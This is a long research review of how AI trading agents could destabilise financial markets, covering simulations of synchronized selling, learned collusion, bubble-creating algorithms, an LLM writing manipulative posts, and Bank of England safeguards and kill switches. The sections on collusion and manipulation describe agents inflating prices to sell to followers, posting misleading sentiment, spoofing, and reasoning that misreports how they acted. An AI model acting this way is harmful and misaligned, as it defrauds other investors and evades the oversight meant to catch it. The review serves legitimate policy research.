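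The agents follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. Kohli chose the settings so that the agents' views would be roughly as similar to one another as those of real AI models.

The prices start from 8,312 days of real returns on 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. Kohli drew random blocks from this record, averaging 20 days each, and joined them into new histories. Using blocks preserves calm and turbulent periods. The agents' orders then move prices according to the square-root rule, with Y set to 1. This effect fades gradually as other traders absorb the orders.

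When many agents sell, prices fall and measured volatility rises. More agents then exceed their volatility targets and sell too. Each of those orders moves the price further, because price impact increases with volatility under the square-root rule. Large price moves also prompt more clients to talk to their agents the next day, which leads to more trading.

A simplified version of the model, in which the price impact is proportional to the order, shows how far such a loop can go:

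total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − κ)

Here κ is the extra fall that the agents' sales cause for each 1% fall in prices. If κ is 0.2, an initial fall of 1% causes a further 0.2%, which causes another 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. If κ is 0.8, the total is 5%. If κ is 1 or more, the fall has no limit. The full simulation is usually more stable because, under the square-root rule, each extra share sold moves the price less than the one before.

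### How many independent opinions the agents have

Millions of clients may receive advice that reflects only a few separate opinions. Kohli estimates the effective number of independent decision-makers, N, in a very large group of clients:

N = 1 ÷ [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

- h is the fraction of the variation in agents' views that comes from the individual client. Kohli assumes 0.4.
- ρ is the fraction of the remaining variation that all AI models have in common. The value of 0.48 comes from the experiments by Ross and colleagues.
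- H measures how concentrated the AI companies' market is. It is the sum of their squared market shares, which is also the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same company. One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66.

The formula comes from comparing pairs of clients. If two clients use the same AI company, the correlation between their agents' views is 1 − h, or 0.6. If they use different companies, their agents share only what all models have in common, so the correlation is 0.6 × 0.48, or about 0.29. Since 66% of pairs use the same company and 34% use different ones, the average correlation is about 0.49. In a very large group of clients, N is 1 divided by that average, or about 2.0.

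| Market for AI models | H | Effective number of decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| A single company | 1 | 1.7 |
| Consumer chatbots, September 2026 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| Business spending on AI models, December 2025 | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| No concentration at all | 0 | 3.5 |

More competition between AI companies makes little difference, because it cannot remove what their models have in common. The amount of personal tailoring matters more, and nobody has measured it. At the current concentration of chatbot use, N is about 1.5 if h is 0.2 and about 12 if h is 0.9. The figure of two therefore depends heavily on the assumed value of h. It also describes only the agents' opinions of shares, not how often their risk rules make them sell together.

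### When the agents' sales deepened a fall

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed down the share index in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The elasticity of this fall with respect to the agents' share of the market was 0.47, so doubling their share makes the fall about 39% larger (2^0.47 ≈ 1.39).

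That growth rate follows largely from the square-root rule, under which an order twice as large has 1.41 times the impact. Kohli also tried a version in which impact was proportional to order size and every agent had an automatic selling rule. In that version, the tail loss rose from 3.08% to 10.52% as the agents' share went from 5% to 20%. With an elasticity of 0.47, the loss would have less than doubled.

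The agents also caused larger tail losses than a traditional robo-adviser, an automated service that in this model reviews each client once every 21 trading days. The two had identical views, but the robo-adviser spread its reviews over the month and checked risk only at those reviews. Tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large under the agents, depending on their share of the market. With a 5% share, the ratio was 1.82, but the margin of error was wide, at 0.79, because Kohli averaged only three runs. The comparison shows the effect of checking and trading every day rather than of using AI, since a conventional program that did the same would cause the same losses in this model.

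Ordinary volatility barely changed, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only that figure would miss the danger.

Tail losses did not rise when more clients used the same AI company. An agent that prefers one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions can move individual prices without lowering the whole market. The index falls when agents move clients' money out of shares and into cash. In the simulation, risk rules determine whether agents do this, and the rules are the same whichever company supplies the model.

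When a single company's agents received false bad news for five days, the index fell further if that company had more clients. The largest fall was 1.05% if the company served 80% of clients and 0.19% if it served 10%. When the false news reached every company's agents, the index fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, regardless of how clients were divided among the companies.

This fits part of the mathematical argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026). The paper considers an attacker who exploits a model shared by many trading agents to make them sell at the same time. Adding more agents that use that model only increases the attacker's reward, whereas using different models or separating the systems can limit the damage. Kohli's results suggest that these measures protect against a fault in one model but not against a rule or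 news source that all the agents share.

Kohli also replayed real crashes with agents managing 10% of the market:

| Episode | Largest fall without agents | Change in the fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, failure of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 2.53 deeper |
| 2008, global financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.48 shallower |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.78 deeper |
| 2020, start of the Covid pandemic | 39.7% | 8.58 deeper |
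| 2022, falling market | 17.8% | 0.15 shallower |

In the simulation, the agents deepened the 2020 fall by 8.58 percentage points, from about 40% to about 48%. Volatility jumped that spring, and many agents cut their holdings at nearly the same time. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and began buying again before the lowest point, but they still pushed prices down by as much as 6%.

The 2020 figure may be too high, for the reason Shiller gave about 1987. Investors already had up to $2 trillion in strategies that respond to volatility, and their selling affected the real prices of 2020. If AI agents took over some of that money, the replay would count part of their selling twice.

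### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested several remedies in markets where agents managed 5% of all shares:

| Remedy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten AI companies | 0% |
| Tailor views more to each client (h of 0.8) | +6% |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limit the agents' total trading on days when it is heavy | −35% |
| Vary the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
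| Combine the last three | −63% |

Dividing clients among AI companies did not help because it changed their agents' opinions but not their risk rules. More tailoring slightly increased the tail loss. Agents with similar opinions crowd into some shares and out of others. Under the square-root rule, further orders in those shares move prices less, so crowding reduces the effect of sales triggered by the risk rules. Tailoring makes opinions more varied, which reduces the crowding and lets those sales move prices more. Adding random noise to the agents' views was worse. In the strongest version, the tail loss rose by 12% and clients lost the equivalent of 2.26% a year, because the agents traded so much more.

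Varying the rules works because agents no longer reach their limits together, though each client still has one. If every client's volatility limit is 12%, one jump in volatility can make all their agents sell. If the limits range from 9% to 15%, some agents have already sold by the time volatility reaches 12%, and others have no reason to sell yet.

The best remedy depends on the type of rule. When all the agents had volatility targets, varying the settings reduced the tail loss by 65% and slower trading reduced it by 19%. When they all had loss limits, slower trading reduced it by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients held different proportions of shares, so their losses differed and their agents reached the loss limits at different times even with identical settings.

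On its own, the trading limit restricted trading on 14.6% of days, but only on 0.7% when Kohli combined it with the other two measures. Such a limit is also less drastic than shutting the agents down. Danielsson (2025) warned in *AI and financial stability* that a shutdown might cause more disruption because firms depend on their AI systems.

The combined remedy cut tail losses by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. Clients were no worse off on average, but those whose agents sold last could still have lost money. The benefit in the 2020 replay is also uncertain. The extra fall shrank from 8.58 to 2.52 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.63 points.

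If the risk comes mainly from shared rules, regulators should measure how much agents buy and sell together. Kohli proposes an index based on the agents' total trading, market volatility and price impact. Kohli calculated it from the first half of each of 240 simulated histories and used it to forecast tail losses in the second half. In histories not used to fit the forecast, the index explained 56% of the variation in those losses, while the concentration of AI companies explained none. Brokers could contribute totals without revealing any client's trades. This is a promising start, but the same model generated the data for designing and testing the index.

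### Why AI could make crises faster

Kohli's agents react to past prices and don't predict what other investors will do next. Banks and funds do, and the economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) build a broader argument on this in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*. They use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe. In their account, AI does this by amplifying existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of liquidity.

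A bank that faces a shock can run, by selling assets and refusing to lend, or stay. For illustration, say that staying earns it $1 million if the market recovers and costs it $19 million if a crisis follows, while running earns nothing. If p is the probability of a crisis, the expected gain from staying, in millions of dollars, is:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 19 = 1 − 20p

The bank should run once p is above 5%, but p depends on what the other banks do. If their selling raises p from 3% to 6%, this bank should run too, even if it has no new information. A run can therefore be rational for every bank and still cause the crisis they fear.

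Better analysis by AI can reveal a real danger sooner. But if banks use the same data and similar models, they are likely to reach the 5% threshold together, whereas slower and less certain people would reach it at different times. AI's speed also makes waiting more dangerous, because a bank that takes an hour to decide may find that its competitors have already sold.

In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) adds that the departments that manage banks' cash are already among the largest users of AI in banking. AI systems can also coordinate without exchanging messages, when one withdraws money, prices move, and the others treat the move as information and follow. They could react within seconds and drain liquidity from markets within minutes or hours, while a response from the authorities may take days or weeks to have its full effect.

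By the same reasoning, AI systems that judge a shock to be minor can calm the market by continuing to lend and buying what others are selling. Danielsson expects crises to become more likely when many firms share a few models. He also warns that AI systems have the least data on crises, which are rare and offer few examples of how firms and governments will behave. The argument is plausible, but a game-theoretic model can show only that such a run makes sense under its assumptions, not how often real AI systems would choose to run.

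The difference between the two models matters most for the remedies. Kohli's agents accept slower trading, and their clients do well on average. A bank that expects others to sell wants to sell first, so it has a strong reason to avoid any rule that makes it wait. Voluntary limits might therefore work for small savers' portfolios but fail among banks and hedge funds. If only some firms slowed down, the others could sell ahead of them, as traders did ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987.

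### How much the simulation can establish

Kohli's explanation of synchronized selling is more convincing than the exact figures, which vary between sets of runs. With what appear to be the same basic settings, the tail loss is 1.41% in one part of the paper and 1.95% in another. That difference is almost as large as the effect of doubling the agents' share of the market. Kohli is the paper's only author and used Claude to help with the literature search, the code and the writing. Kohli has published the code and data, so other researchers can check them.

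That share is also an assumption. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions, but asking a chatbot about a stock is very different from letting an agent sell it. If agents managed 10% of the market, as in the 2020 replay, they would control several times the proportion that portfolio insurance covered in 1987. Kohli also had to assume how many agents would follow each risk rule, because there is no large-scale data yet on real agents' trades.

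The simulation covers only 20 large US companies. It leaves out bonds and the shares of small companies, where the same sales would usually move prices more. It also leaves out investors who look for bargains after a fall, who would make falls milder, and investors who sell early because they expect the agents to sell, who could make falls worse. When Kohli assumed that buyers withdrew more sharply in a crisis, one of three simulated markets collapsed completely, but all three survived with the combined remedy.

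The finding about AI companies is the least secure, because it depends on the AI model not making the decision to leave the market. A real agent might make that decision itself. The three LLMs that Wang and Saxena tested did not all respond to alarming news the same way, so the choice of model could affect how many clients sell. Dividing clients among companies might then reduce market-wide selling after all, at least when the companies' models respond differently.

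Xia and colleagues found no large-scale studies of how groups of trading agents affect markets, and they regard simulations mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. Brokers could test the hypothesis that agents sell together by comparing accounts run by agents with similar accounts run by people on any day when the market falls by a few per cent. If the agents' accounts sold no more and no sooner than the others, Shiller's objection would apply to them as well. If they sold together within minutes, the broker could check whether they shared a model, a news source or a risk rule.

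## AI traders that learn to collude or manipulate prices

An AI agent can harm a market without making any mistake if its most profitable trades also make prices less accurate or less stable. In simulations, trading algorithms have learned to hold back their orders so that all of them earned more, and to push a price up and then sell to investors who followed it. Nobody programmed them to do this, and they could not communicate. They were acting strategically, unlike the LLMs that made similar trades because they had read the same commentary. Ren and colleagues found no study that records agents from different firms coordinating in a live market.

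### A market with two informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two algorithms trade a new asset each period, and only they receive its true value beforehand. The other participants are noise traders, who trade at random, and investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the algorithms' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them.

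The algorithms are not language models. They use Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every possible order in every situation, where a situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 price levels, 10 levels for each value and 15 order sizes, the table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries. After each trade, the algorithm updates one of them:

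new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The 0.95 makes later profits count slightly less than immediate ones. At first the algorithm experiments by choosing most of its orders at random. Over time it experiments less and more often picks the order with the highest estimate.

The two algorithms would earn more if they both traded less. Suppose investors expect an asset to be worth $100, but both algorithms see that it is worth $112. Each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and noise traders' orders cancel out. The paper's formulas for competing traders and for a cartel then give these results:

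| Orders | Price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4,000 (competition) | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both buy 3,000 (cartel) | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| First buys 4,500, second buys 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

When both traders buy 4,000 shares, neither can earn more by changing its own order. If they formed a cartel, each would buy 3,000 instead, which would keep the price lower and leave both better off. But each could then gain $2,250 at the other's expense by buying more than agreed. Human traders usually need to talk to each other to sustain a cartel, which gives investigators evidence to find.

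### How the algorithms learned to hold back

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions for each version of the market, ending each session only after both algorithms' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods. In a wide range of settings, the algorithms earned more than traders who competed with each other would, and they did so in two different ways.

When there was little random trading, the algorithms learned to punish large orders. In the example above, a price of $106 would mean that both traders had held back, and a price of $107.50 that one had not. At first, large orders looked profitable because the rival was still choosing at random. Once both algorithms placed large orders regularly, the estimated profits fell to the competitive level. Through occasional experiments, the algorithms then found that small orders earned more after periods with only moderate price moves.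 Both began to choose small orders after such periods, which kept the price moves moderate. After a big price move, large orders still had the highest estimated profits, so both algorithms switched back to them for a while.

An algorithm that deviated lost the benefits of cooperation for a time. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. The algorithms used it without any information about whom they were trading against.

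Heavy random trading hides each algorithm's trades from its rival, so punishment no longer works. The algorithms still limited their trades, this time because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose noise traders happen to buy 8,000 shares in the same period, which adds $8 to the price. If both algorithms buy 4,000 shares, they pay $116 for an asset worth $112, and each loses $16,000. If both buy 3,000, they pay $114, and each loses only $6,000.

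After heavy losses, an algorithm lowers its estimate for the large order and stops choosing it, so it rarely gathers the evidence that would correct the estimate. After lucky gains, it overestimates the large order, uses it again and soon corrects the estimate. Mistakes that make large orders look bad therefore last longer than mistakes that make them look good. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, because the algorithm cuts off options that it should have kept. When both algorithms do this, each benefits because the other avoids large orders more than it should.

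These algorithms usually learn to avoid a risky trade only after a very large loss or several smaller ones, because each new result has a weight of only 1% in the update. Fortune (2025) oversimplified this by describing them as learning never to repeat a risky trade that had gone badly. The researchers call the punishment outcome "artificial intelligence" and the over-pruning outcome "artificial stupidity."

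Changes in the market affect them differently:

| Change | Collusion through punishment | Collusion through over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer informed traders | Increases | Increases |
| Less random trading | Increases | Decreases |
| More weight on future profits | Increases | Hardly changes |

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) also found that collusion appeared at low and high levels of random trading but not at levels in between. Punishment also requires many investors who ignore news. Without them, informed traders must hide what they know, and prices reveal too little for either algorithm to detect a large order.

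### What the collusion does to prices

The more the algorithms earned above the competitive level, the less liquid the market was and the less accurate its prices, whichever way they had learned to collude. In the example, the price is $4 away from the asset's true value when the traders compete and $6 away when they act as a cartel. That makes the pricing error 50% larger, although the cartel's profit is only 12.5% higher. The investors on the other side of the trades lose $36,000 instead of $32,000.

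This kind of collusion would not cause a market shock directly. When traders hold back, the price reacts less to news, so the market may look calmer than it should. The danger is that a large order from someone else moves the price further when liquidity is low. In a real market, mispricing could also build up over weeks and then correct suddenly. The simulation can't show this because each asset expires after one period.

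### Buying, drawing in followers and selling to them

The algorithms in that study react to past results but do not plan. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reported in October on newer work by the same researchers, in which algorithms also anticipate how today's trades will affect later prices. These algorithms learned to create price bubbles and profit from them.

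*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with two other important groups. Positive-feedback investors buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Arbitrageurs would normally sell an overpriced asset until its price was right again, but they have limited means to do so. Goldstein describes a path in which the asset's true value rises, and the algorithms then buy heavily together and push the price above that value. Their buying attracts the positive-feedback investors, and the algorithms sell while the price is still too high. The algorithms can also drive a falling price too low and profit from the recovery.

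A simple example shows where the money comes from. Suppose a share is worth $100 throughout, and the price rises or falls by $1 for every 10,000 shares that investors buy or sell. Two AI agents each buy 20,000 shares, and followers then buy 7,500 shares for each dollar by which the price has risen:

| Step | Trade | Price change | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents buy 40,000 shares | $100 to $104 | $102.00 |
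| 2 | Followers buy 30,000 shares | $104 to $107 | $105.50 |
| 3 | Agents sell 40,000 shares | $107 to $103 | $105.00 |
| 4 | Followers sell 30,000 shares | $103 to $100 | $101.50 |

The agents buy at an average of $102 and sell at an average of $105, so they earn $3 on each of 40,000 shares, or $120,000. The followers lose the same amount. The share price ends where it started, and no news about the company has come out.

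Arbitrageurs can ruin the plan. In this example, the agents' total profit depends on who trades between their purchase and their sale:

profit = agents' shares × (followers' purchases − arbitrageurs' sales) ÷ 10,000

If arbitrageurs sell 40,000 shares during step 2, the price falls from $104 to $103 despite the followers' purchases. The agents then sell at an average of $101 and lose $40,000. This fits Dou's finding that the algorithms settled on destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong.

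Each agent also has to rely on the other not to sell early. If one sells all its shares just before the other in step 3, it gets an average of $106 a share and earns $80,000, while the other gets $104 and earns only $40,000. Each therefore has an incentive to sell a little earlier than planned, and if both expect this, the bubble may never grow. Dou calls this problem time inconsistency. When no large bubble forms, the algorithms also can't easily punish a partner that departs from the plan. They nevertheless learned to coordinate, using a more elaborate version of the price triggers in the earlier study.

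The resulting prices are fragile because much of the demand depends on the price continuing to rise. When the agents sell, they remove their own demand and give the followers a reason to sell too. Goldstein's presentation slides describe a "crash-like reversal". In a real market, stop-loss orders and investors who had borrowed to buy could make the fall much steeper than in the example.

Other AI agents could be among the followers, since the LLM agents that Ouyang and Sui tested tended to expect price rises to continue. A few planning agents might therefore find more followers to exploit as investors hand over more decisions to LLMs. No experiment has yet put both kinds of agent in the same market.

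### An algorithm that learned what to post

An agent can also use words to get other traders to follow it. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading algorithm control of an LLM that wrote social media posts. To avoid committing securities fraud, Byrd kept the posts on a simulated feed with no connection to the internet.

The algorithm learned by trial and error, like those in the Wharton studies, but used a more advanced method based on neural networks. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to buy or sell and how positive or negative a post should be. Software turned that tone into a phrase such as "extremely negative", and a small Llama model wrote the post. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their tone. Byrd told the algorithm only to maximise its reward,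 the change in its portfolio's value, and did not tell it what its actions meant.

Byrd ran the experiment with real order records from five days of trading in eight shares and one fund. Being able to post raised the algorithm's average profit by 50%, from about $533 to $803 a session, and its profit rose in seven of the nine securities. The other trader's average loss grew by 14%. The algorithm had apparently learned to use its posts to steer the other trader. One post accused other people of trying to "pump and dump", which means talking up a share before selling it.

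The 50% figure makes the result look more secure than it is. The other trader's average loss grew by only about $2.50, while the algorithm's profit grew by $270. Most of the gain must have come from trading against the historical orders, which couldn't react to the algorithm, or from chance. Profits varied greatly between runs. If the runs were independent, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six. Both sets of runs used the same days, so comparing runs for the same share and day could give a clearer answer.

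Byrd also tested the algorithm on the same data it had learned from. In an earlier test without posting, its average profit fell from more than $500 to about $20 when it traded later the same day. The target was also easy to fool because it followed a fixed rule and could not learn to ignore misleading posts. Byrd suggests replacing it with a trader that learns, to see how much manipulation it takes before readers stop trusting the feed.

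Algorithms can learn to send false signals through orders as well as posts. Byrd cites a 2022 experiment in which a trading algorithm discovered spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them.

### When instability itself is profitable

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that "models might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely. The committee added that collusion or manipulation could emerge without the knowledge of the people responsible for the models.

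This was a scenario for a future in which firms give advanced models more autonomy. The committee reported no cases of models behaving this way and wrote that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used.

A market-making agent rewarded only for profit could learn to withdraw at the worst moment, even though its owner wanted it to keep the market liquid. Suppose the agent normally buys at $19.99 and sells at $20.01, earning 2 cents a share. If it stops quoting when other market makers are nervous, the gap between buying and selling prices might widen to 20 cents. If it then returned and traded 30,000 shares at that gap, it would earn $6,000, as much as it normally earns on 300,000 shares.

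The planning research gives the warning some support, because the simulated algorithms profited from instability they had created. But a bubble in one asset is much smaller than a crisis across markets, and causing a crisis would be risky for an agent that owned shares or depended on borrowed money. Crises are also so rare that an agent could hardly learn that they are profitable by trial and error in real markets. It would more likely learn this in a simulated market, where its developers could generate as many crises as they liked.

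### Would trading agents in real markets do the same?

The algorithms in these studies are much simpler than LLM agents. A Q-learner takes in a few numbers and needs a huge amount of practice, while an LLM starts with general knowledge and may decide after reading a single page of news. In experiments on withdrawals from an investment fund, Q-learners coordinated well but withdrew too much money when the fund might default, whereas LLMs held more varied beliefs and coordinated less. The researchers told Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that the two would probably respond differently to swing pricing, a rule that makes departing investors bear the cost of their withdrawals.

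LLMs can nevertheless learn to avoid competing. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers and quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered these prices. However, the LLMs in Hansen and Lee's trading game mostly ignored other players' trades, and an agent that ignores those trades cannot punish a rival for competing.

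Long training times also make it harder to apply the Wharton results to real markets. The sessions in the first study took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second during US trading hours, that would take roughly 3 to 8,500 years. At one trade a millisecond, it would take from less than a day to more than eight years. The algorithms would also lose money on random orders while they learned. Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms often train algorithms in simulated markets before using them in real ones.

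That answer works better for over-pruning than for punishment. An algorithm that has become too cautious in its owner's simulator will still be cautious against rivals it did not train with. Punishment works only if the rival responds to price moves in a compatible way, and two firms that train their algorithms separately have no obvious reason to end up with compatible ones. They might if they bought the same trading software or continued the training in the live market.

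Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents carry over to real markets more easily than experiments on people, because an AI agent does not distinguish a laboratory from a real market. A Q-learner does not, but an LLM may recognise a test, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did when Wang and Saxena showed it a famous hoax. More importantly, even an agent that behaves identically in a laboratory and a real market may get different results, because it faces different traders.

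New competitors are one such difference. In the cartel example, an asset worth $112 trades at $106, which should attract anyone else who knows its value. If a third informed trader joins while the first two each buy 3,000 shares, its most profitable order is also 3,000 shares. The price rises to $109, and each of the original traders earns $9,000 instead of $18,000. Competition among three traders would produce the same result, so a single newcomer removes the whole benefit of collusion.

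But the newcomer might also learn to hold back. If all three traders bought only 2,000 shares each, each would earn $12,000. Dou and colleagues found that collusion weakened as the number of informed traders grew. Competition therefore helps, but it helps least in markets where only a few firms have the data and speed to trade on the same information.

Surveillance may also deter some manipulation. In one auction experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, AI sellers colluded less under regulatory oversight. But market surveillance has little to detect when traders collude by placing smaller orders than they otherwise would, because the orders are real and the traders exchange no messages. Researchers also cannot easily check whether prices are less accurate where learning algorithms trade. As Goldstein points out, they have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

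### Manipulation without intent

Dou and colleagues say that their algorithms collude without "agreement, communication, or intent". The financial writer Aaron Brown objected in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that this is a contradiction, asking, "How can you have wrongdoing without intent?" He argues that collusion means a secret agreement, so traders who have agreed on nothing cannot be colluding.

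The objection is strongest for over-pruning. An algorithm that places small orders because large ones have lost money is being cautious, and no law requires traders to place large orders. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier researchers would not call this collusion. They use the term because the algorithms earn more than competitors would and each could gain in the short run by trading more. Other investors are harmed whatever the behavior is called, but whether anyone should be punished depends on whether it counts as collusion.

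Law enforcement has the same difficulty. According to Dou and colleagues, competition authorities look for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, and these algorithms produce neither. Goldstein argues that regulators may need a different approach when the traders are algorithms. He considers the case for one stronger for bubbles than for collusion, because bubbles threaten the market's stability as well as its fairness.

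Manipulation could be hard to prove even when an agent has created a bubble. Many honest investors also hope to buy a share, watch it rise and sell it. A manipulator normally differs from a lucky investor in having planned to mislead others, and the firm that owns the agent may have had no such plan. If the agent also posted misleading claims, investigators would have better evidence, because they could compare the posts with the facts and with the agent's trades. US law has treated pump-and-dump schemes as fraud since at least 1934.

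LLM agents leave written reasoning, but it may not be reliable enough to establish their intent. In a study that Ren and colleagues cite, the LLM that colluded most openly stated that it intended to cooperate, but its reasoning did not accurately reflect how it set prices. The LLM with the most accurate reasoning also kept its prices above the competitive level. An investigator who searched only for incriminating statements could therefore miss an agent that was harming its customers.

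Regulators can instead hold the people who deploy an agent responsible for how they train and supervise it. The Bank of England's committee pointed out that UK rules already prohibit market manipulation and make named senior managers accountable for parts of their firm's conduct. The first time an algorithm learned to manipulate prices, a manager could reasonably say that nobody foresaw it. That excuse would be much weaker if the firm's own simulations had shown the algorithm inflating prices and selling to followers before it traded with real money.

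## The Bank of England's search for safeguards

Between 2024 and 2026 the Bank of England moved from considering hypothetical AI trading agents to asking how authorities could stop them. It has not announced a trading halt designed for agents. Brokers and exchanges already use order limits, trading pauses and kill switches (controls that stop a trading system at once). These controls work whether an order comes from a person, an ordinary program or an agent. They should contain many of the failures that involve a single agent, but they are weaker when thousands of agents each place a small, valid order. A kill switch for all AI traders is meant to address that problem, but nobody can yet identify those traders reliably, and stopping them could remove buyers as well as sellers.

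### From thought experiment to policy question

In *Monsters in the deep* (2024), Jonathan Hall, a former trader and outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, described two imaginary trading agents built on neural networks. Val estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs from that estimate. Flo predicts what other traders will do, and might learn to make a shock worse because instability is profitable.

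Val could cause trouble by trading well. If it outperforms human traders, investors move their money to it and the humans leave. As more money follows the same strategy, each trade earns less, so firms borrow more to keep their profits up. Hall had seen this in the 1990s, when banks and funds hired mathematicians to trade in the style of the hedge fund LTCM, which almost collapsed in 1998. He thought new AI models might make markets more varied at first and less varied later.

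He also recalled an experiment in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda made a neural network confidently label it a gibbon. An equally small change in prices might turn Val's "buy" into a "strong sell", and its supervisor could not easily tell whether the agent had made an error or noticed something important. Hall still wanted every such agent to have loss limits, human oversight and a kill switch, although the panda example suggests that a supervisor may not know when to use the switch.

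Hall said he was not seeing any of this in the market. In October 2025 he told the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system no longer works normally. If the Bank became concerned, he said, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators.

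The MPs later accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests designed around AI. In April, Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that posed systemic risk, but that the risk could grow rapidly. The Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

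By the end of June, Breeden was raising the idea of controls that could restrict or halt trading across a whole market if "faulty AI models" caused a crash. She offered this as a question for research, not as a proposed rule. She also said that regulators had not designed their existing frameworks for autonomous agents, and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does. If so, regulators cannot rely on human approval of each action, which would be the simplest safeguard.

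In November Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later the Bank of England wrote in its *Financial Stability Report* that recent incidents had illustrated the difficulty of "aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". The Hugging Face break-in, which came to light after the Bank's July report, was an incident of this kind. It is little evidence of how agents trade, but it is a good reason not to rely on a safeguard that works only if the agent follows its instructions.

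The Bank still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, published in October, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of work, so the share of firms with a fully autonomous trader may be far below 2%. They also count firms rather than money, and one very large firm could matter more than dozens of small ones.

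### What Project Logos can test

The Bank's main experiment on trading agents is Project Logos, which it runs with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which LLM agents manage portfolios. Researchers will compare these agents with asset managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. They want to know how the LLM agents interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints, and what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike.

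The comparison with fixed rules is the most useful part of the design. If the LLM agents and the fixed-rule agents all sell together after the same shock, the cause may be a risk limit they share, in which case replacing the LLM would not help. If only the LLM agents sell together, the cause is more likely to be how they read the news. Kohli's simulation of AI advisers could not separate these explanations because none of its agents used a language model.

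According to its poster, the BIS's *Project Logos* aims, among other things, to test "interventions", and is due to produce a proof of concept and a report. There are no published results yet. In late November, Business Quarter still described the project as work in progress.

The project studies portfolio managers, who decide what to own, but a crash that unfolds in minutes also depends on market makers, who decide whether to keep quoting prices. So even if Logos showed that agents would try to sell at the same time, it might not show how far the price would fall. Its results may also date quickly, because a safeguard tuned to the models of mid-2026 would need retesting whenever firms switched to new ones.

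### Safeguards from the order to the bank

The existing and proposed safeguards act at different points between an agent's decision and the wider financial system:

| Safeguard | Trigger | Who decides | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order limits at the broker | An order breaks a limit on size, price or credit | The broker's software | Many small orders that each pass |
| A firm's own kill switch | A large loss, a flood of orders or a supervisor's judgment | The firm | Trades already made, and other firms' agents |
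| Price limits on one share (US) | Quotes stay at the edge of a price band for 15 seconds | Exchanges, automatically | A slower, steady fall |
| Market-wide circuit breaker (US) | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | Exchanges, automatically | Smaller falls, and selling after the restart |
| Kill switch for AI traders | No agreed trigger | No agreed authority | People and ordinary programs that act on AI advice |
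| Backup between banks | A bank's main systems fail | Banks and authorities, under a plan made beforehand | Falling prices, and faults in technology that both banks use |

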